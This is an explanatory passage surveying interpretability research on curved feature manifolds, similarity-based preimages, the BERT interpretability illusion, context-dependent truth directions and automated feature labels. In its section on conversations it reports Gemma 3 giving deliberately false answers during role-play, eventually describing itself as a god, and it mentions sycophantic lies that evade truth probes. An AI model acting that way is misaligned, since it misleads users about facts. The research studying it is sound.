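A range is easier to interpret if similarity falls steadily as the values move apart. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, worked out when this happens. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own direction, that the direction changes continuously with the value, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends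 only on the distance:

cos = g(d²), where g decreases at d = 0

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance between their endpoints is 2 − 2cos. A small step d in the value therefore moves the vector by about √(−2g′(0)) · d, where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem:

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the feature

Distances along the curve are then proportional to distances between the values, even if the curve bends in complicated ways. For example, the factor is 1 for the centered circle and 0.45 everywhere on the circle shifted by twice its radius. The shift preserves the order and relative spacing of the days but changes which of them match at 0.85.

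The assumption covers only nearby values. Modell and colleagues measured longer distances by linking each activation to its nearest neighbors and adding up the steps along the shortest route. They did this for dates and colors in an OpenAI text-embedding model and for years in GPT-2 Small. For dates, distance along the curve had a 0.97 correlation with calendar distance, although direct cosine similarity stopped tracking calendar distance when dates were far apart. The evidence for colors was weaker.

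The years of the twentieth century lay in nearly perfect order, with recent years spaced farther apart. Modell and colleagues got a correlation of 0.99 after replacing each year with the logarithm of the time until 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. They chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. If the scale is right, a threshold that includes ten years on either side of 1919 would include only about four on either side of 1979, so a range measured for one query may be wrong for another.

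The method has other limits. A researcher has to guess a suitable distance first, which is hard for something like emotions. One false link between neighbors can also create a shortcut across the curve and badly distort the measured distances. For the text embeddings, Modell and colleagues had to keep only a few main dimensions, and the ones they dropped often had clear structure too. In three dimensions, the circles of days and months from Mistral 7B also bend up and down out of the plane.

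### Distant values that become similar again

A curve that bends through several dimensions can come back toward an earlier part of itself. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They studied how it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line.

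The average activations after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of the variation between them. Moving the activation along this curve changed where the model broke the line. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a linear probe can succeed even when the values don't lie on a straight line.

Nearby counts had similar directions. As the counts moved farther apart, their cosine similarity fell below zero and then became positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing" and attribute it to fitting the directions into too few dimensions. Ideally, each count's direction would be similar to its neighbors' and perpendicular to all the others, but this takes far more than six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues note that other researchers had seen the same pattern in GPT-2's position vectors.

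Can a distant value become similar enough to enter a preimage? Gurnee and colleagues illustrate ringing with points around a circle, squeezed into five dimensions. In the simplest version, where all five dimensions have equal weight, the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is

cos = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The similarity falls from 1 to −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.20 at the point opposite the query, which is far below any threshold a reader would use. A constant part can change this, as it did for the days. If every activation also contains the same perpendicular vector, 2.2 times as long as the rest, the similarity is 0.86 at the opposite point and 0.79 at its lowest. With a threshold of 0.85, the preimage then contains values within 64° of the query and values within 21° of the opposite point, but none in between.

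Ringing alone is therefore unlikely to put distant values into a preimage at 0.85, but ringing combined with a large constant part could. A reader might then mistake the two separate ranges of values for two features. Where the values are known, plotting similarity against them would reveal the ripple.

These ripples have little effect on the model itself, because its attention heads turn scores into weights with an exponential function, which makes a weak second peak almost irrelevant. The heads can also change the angles between directions. In the residual stream, the directions for a character count and for the same line width have a similarity of at most about 0.25, so a cosine search would find no connection between them. One attention head rotates them so that a count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger line width, which lets the head detect that the end of the line is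 near.

Gurnee and colleagues also measure precision without a similarity threshold. Classifiers trained to predict the count after the first of these layers had a typical error of 5 characters. The model's features for the count covered wider ranges at higher counts, so here too a single range would not describe the whole curve.

### Regions instead of directions

One response to curved features is to stop looking for directions that apply everywhere. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into many regions and describes each activation by its region and its position inside it:

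x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

Here μ_k is the center of region k, the columns of W_k are the main directions in which activations vary there, and z gives the position along them. The method, a mixture of factor analyzers, learns all the regions together by maximizing the likelihood of the observed activations. It assigns each activation to the region that best explains it, based on its location and not just its direction. Two activations that point the same way but differ greatly in length can therefore belong to different regions.

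A long curve would become a chain of regions, each covering a nearly flat piece. Seven separate days could become seven regions, or one region with the differences between days inside it. The outcome depends partly on the number of regions, which the researchers set in advance at about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000, with ten directions in each. More regions generally meant narrower ones, so this number affects the level of detail much as a threshold does. In Gemma-2-2B, many regions centered on a particular word. In Llama-3.1-8B, most covered broad themes even with about 32,000 regions.

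A concept can also extend over several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors, and 20% with all three. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger neighborhood of emotions. Someone who reads only one region could miss the larger concept, just as reading only one preimage shows one stretch of a curve.

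*From Directions to Regions* tests the method by changing one piece of information inside a model, such as a city's continent, and checking whether the model's answer changes as intended. The table compares the method with sparse autoencoders and with DAS, which uses labeled examples to learn a subspace for each piece of information.

| Model | Information changed | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | DAS |
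|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Position of the correct choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Position of the correct choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

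The regions beat the sparse autoencoders in every comparison, but DAS beat them in six of the eight. The regions came from the benchmark's own training examples, which may have given them an advantage over autoencoders trained on general text. The test also used labels to select the relevant centers and directions, so only the search for regions was unsupervised.

Using only the centers worked as well as the full method for continents, languages and countries in Gemma, but it reduced accuracy from 80% to 39% for the position of the correct choice in a multiple-choice question. Information about that position lies mostly in the differences within regions, so a reader who looked only at an activation's region would miss it.

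The centers were also useful for steering, which means pushing a model to write about a chosen concept. They usually did better than sparse autoencoder features, roughly doubling the median score in Gemma, though not at layer 8 of Llama. Telling the model in the prompt what to write about worked better than the centers, as did ReFT-r1, a method trained on labeled examples.

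## One direction with different meanings in different texts

A preimage can mislead even when its matches are close and share an obvious property, because that property may come from the texts in the database and not from the activation. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) showed this problem in a related method, which interprets a direction by looking at the inputs that score highest on it. These inputs often seemed to share a clear concept, but the concept changed when the inputs came from a different collection of texts.

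### Three meanings for one neuron

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It puts a special token at the start of each sentence, and researchers often use that token's final activation, a vector of 768 numbers, to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They picked neurons (single entries of the vector) and, for each one, listed the ten sentences in each collection with the highest value.

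For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who searched only one collection would have no reason to doubt the pattern they found.

To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two people judging each set. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

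| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that the model uses a direction. NDM's subspaces could be tested the same way, by having a reader interpret preimages from them and from randomly rotated subspaces without knowing which were which.

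Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations for why one direction can seem to have different meanings in different texts. The text collections occupy regions of the space distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually tell which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the top ten sentences may share a topic whatever the neuron encodes. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

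The evidence for the second explanation is weaker than for the first. If a pattern comes from a cluster, the top sentences should be about as close to one another as each is to its nearest neighbors. A score measuring this, from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but scores this low are little evidence that clusters are the main cause. Unusual sentences also contribute. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, though the illusion remained after the researchers removed them.

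Some directions kept a meaning across collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four. The rates expected by chance are about 1.7% in one collection and less than one in ten million in all four.

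### What carries over to cosine preimages

A neuron's value for a sentence vector x is its projection onto the neuron's axis v:

x · v = ‖x‖ cos(x, v)

Most of the BERT vectors had a length of about 14, so ranking sentences by cosine similarity should give almost the same order as ranking them by dot product. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled the vectors to equal length and confirmed that the top sentences were mostly the same.

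The more important difference is how close the top sentences are to the direction. The neurons' values typically fell between −1 and 1. A sentence with a value of 1 and a vector of length 14 has a cosine similarity of 1/14, or about 0.07, to the neuron's axis. Only 0.5% of its squared length is along that axis, so the top sentences could easily share something unrelated to the neuron in the other 99.5%. In a preimage with a threshold of 0.85, at least 72% of each match's squared length lies along the query. Questions about songs and reports of historical events could both appear there only if the model gave them similar directions in that subspace.

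A preimage is also centered on a real activation, so by design it covers a cluster of neighboring activations. A researcher can still go wrong by generalizing from a few clusters to a whole subspace. In GPT-2 Small, for example, one subspace groups different repeated words for some queries and copies of a single word for others.

New texts also affect the two methods differently. In the BERT experiment, each collection produced its own top ten. With a fixed query and threshold, adding texts to a database can only add matches, so any property shared by every match in the larger database is also shared by every match in the smaller one. A narrow database makes readings too specific, and a broader one can correct them.

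### When every text has the property

A narrow database can also hide a property, because readers tend to ignore whatever all the texts have in common. This may have happened with head 5.9 of GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues found that in sentences where one of two people gives the other something, this head helps the model name the recipient by influencing later heads that attend to the giver's repeated name. They did not establish what information the head passes on. When Huang and colleagues interpreted its output, they found almost nothing, except perhaps something about the sentence template.

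Huang and colleagues suggest that the head may detect this kind of sentence, which has two names, one of them repeated. Its output could cause the later heads to attend to the second occurrence of the repeated name. Their decoder had learned to write only sentences of this kind, so every candidate preimage already had this property, and the matches would look just as varied if the head encoded nothing.

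Searching ordinary text for matches would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the matches were mostly passages with a repeated name, the head would be detecting that repetition, whereas matches of every kind would mean that its output hardly depends on the text. Huang and colleagues leave this wider search to future work.

A varied database may still be too small. After the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, many queries in one subspace returned too few matches to interpret, which Huang and Hahn attribute to their database's limited size. The earlier query for "under", in the previous-token subspace after the fifth layer, also returned too few matches, but they suspect that its activation encodes both "copyrighted" and "work". The two explanations are compatible, because a query that encodes a combination of words can only match texts with that combination, which are rarer than texts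 with just one of the words.

Suppose a combination occurs once in a million tokens. A database of 1,178,970 activations would contain it 1.2 times on average and, if occurrences are scattered at random, would miss it completely about 31% of the time. To expect ten matches, the combination would have to occur about once in 118,000 tokens. Researchers can instead write the missing texts, which for "under" would be unrelated sentences that all contain "copyrighted work under". If these reached a similarity of 0.85, the database had lacked such sentences, and if they didn't, the subspace would have to encode something else as well.

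### Separating two properties that occur together

Suppose a database contains only formal medical articles and chatty legal forum posts. The query comes from a medical article, and all its matches are medical articles. The subspace could encode the topic, the style or both.

Let the two topics have perpendicular directions, and the two styles another pair of perpendicular directions. If the topic component has length a and the style component has length b in every text, then a text with the same topic but the other style has a similarity to the query of

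cos = a² / (a² + b²)

A text with the same style but the other topic has a similarity of b² / (a² + b²). The table gives the results for four possible subspaces.

| What the subspace encodes | Formal medical | Chatty legal | Chatty medical | Formal legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Style only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, equally strongly | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both, with topic three times as strong | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

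The original database contains only medical articles and legal forum posts, and all four subspaces give identical results on these. Adding more of them would make the preimage larger and more convincing but would not make the answer clearer. A second database that also contained medical forum posts and legal contracts would distinguish the subspaces.

Without such a database, a researcher can write the missing texts as counterexamples. A chatty medical post tests the claim that the subspace encodes style, and a formal contract tests the claim that it encodes topic. If the post matches and the contract doesn't, topic is the better reading. If neither matches, the subspace probably encodes both.

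The similarities give more information than whether a text passes the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the subspace in the last row matches the same texts as one that encodes only the topic, but chatty medical texts have a similarity of 0.9, which shows that style has some effect.

Counterexamples are easy to write for sums, where one digit can change while the others stay the same. They are harder to write for English text. Making a medical article chatty also changes its vocabulary and sentence length, and any of these changes could lower the similarity. Testing several versions of the same passage helps to separate these causes, especially if each version changes something different. Counterexamples also test only the alternative readings that somebody has thought of.

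### Directions in changing contexts

The worked example assumes that "medical" has the same direction in formal and chatty texts. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyzes directions that depend on context, using red and blue squares and circles. Let u_red be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let u_blue be the same difference for blue shapes. A probe trained on red shapes works on blue ones only to the extent that u_red and u_blue line up. If they are perpendicular, the probe can't tell blue squares from blue circles. If they point in opposite directions, it labels blue squares as circles and blue circles as squares. A preimage could also wrongly match red squares with blue circles in that case.

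Most of the recent evidence on real models concerns truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically transformed statements, question answering and examples given in the prompt. Not every model had a consistent truth direction, but more capable models had stronger ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics. They failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies in settings that invert the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well, so a direction that works across them exists, but training on one kind may not find it.

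Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerged in earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning. Instructing the model to judge correctness changed both the directions' geometry and how well they transferred.

A direction's meaning can reverse within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. They paired yes/no questions with both possible answers and trained a classifier on the activation at the answer to separate true answers from false ones. With no earlier conversation, the resulting direction cleanly separated true from false answers to new questions. After a short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave some reversed answers, false answers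 scored as more factual than true ones.

The direction might have represented what the model should say, which is normally the truth. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, with the true answers still labeled as true. The direction found with this data still separated true answers from false ones on opposite day, but it reversed in two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The scores reversed only for questions related to the conversation, while those for generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on generic factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

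Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as letting Gemma take part in one. When Gemma played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

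This looks like another case of two properties that usually occur together. In a short prompt, the true answer is also the one that suits the model's role, but in a long role-play the two differ. The direction may therefore have always meant something like "true according to the current speaker", in which case "factual" was the wrong name for it. The switching between speakers supports this view, and Lampinen and colleagues also think role-play explains their results better than a change in the model's beliefs does. But a lie detector built on this direction would fail under either explanation.

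Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations and concepts. They also measured truth after the answer appeared, so their results don't show that the direction influenced the answer. They used a trained direction instead of a cosine search, which might find different neighbors. But if a database contains no long role-plays, its preimages cannot reveal a change in the direction's meaning that occurs only in long role-plays.

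Directions for changing a model's output seem to depend even more on context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) calculated which change to an activation would most promote words related to a concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across contexts, and directions kept only 10–40% of their alignment when moved to another context. This is compatible with the more stable results from probes, because a concept's representation could stay the same while later layers respond to it differently. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the direction that best predicts a concept is not the one that changes the output most effectively, since prediction can use anything correlated with the concept.

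A direction can also be partly stable across contexts. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) presents a method that learns one direction shared by all contexts and a separate correction for each. The method recovered both parts in a partly artificial test where the researchers knew the right answer. A simpler check with preimages is to search several kinds of text separately with the same query and compare the readings.

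### Naming the shared property

A person still has to name the property the matching texts share. The BERT annotators found patterns in 19 of their 58 individual judgments of random sentences, about a third. They also differed widely, reporting from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction. One person's label for a set of matches is therefore weak evidence unless we know how often that person finds patterns in random texts. We could measure this by having the person label preimages mixed with random sets from the same database, without knowing which are which.

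Language models can write the labels too. Huang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3 preimages from their addition model and judged that it identified the main information in almost all cases. One exception was a first-layer head, examined just before the addition model writes the third digit of the answer. The researchers had concluded that this head encodes the tens digit of one or both numbers being added. Claude reported no consistent pattern in those numbers and mentioned digits of the answer instead. The researchers compared Claude's labels only with their own, which doesn't show whether the labels are accurate.

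A label can fit every example and still be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automated labels for sparse autoencoder features. One feature had the label "web development instructions", but texts written from that description did not activate it at all. The feature responded to the programming language Dart. Another had the label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. We can test a preimage's label the same way, by writing new texts from the label alone and measuring how many pass the threshold.

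Labels may also fail to carry over to a new task. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) identified features that distinguish good summaries from poor ones, but the features' published labels were mostly about things unrelated to quality, such as numbers and code. A small language model had written those labels from the texts that activated each feature most strongly. The labels may be wrong, or the features may respond to something different in summaries than in those texts.

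Held-out texts, which the labeler has not seen, provide a fairer test. *SAGE* (2025) scores a description by how well it predicts a feature's activation on such texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels, each with about 500,000 tokens. Two language models write descriptions and test each other's. Some test examples are deliberately hard, because a similar feature is active but the described feature isn't. For a preimage, texts just below the similarity threshold could serve as hard examples.

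Prediction scores need a baseline as well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test in which a language model sees a label and texts with marked tokens, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 Small, the wrong examples had an average of 3.6 marks and the right ones 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, without reading the label, reached 90.2% accuracy on new features, while the language models reached 84.4%.

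Chen then built a test from ordinary text without such clues, in which a model predicted how active the feature was at each token. The predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 when the model had the correct label and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. This test showed, as the original scores could not, that the labels contained information about the features.
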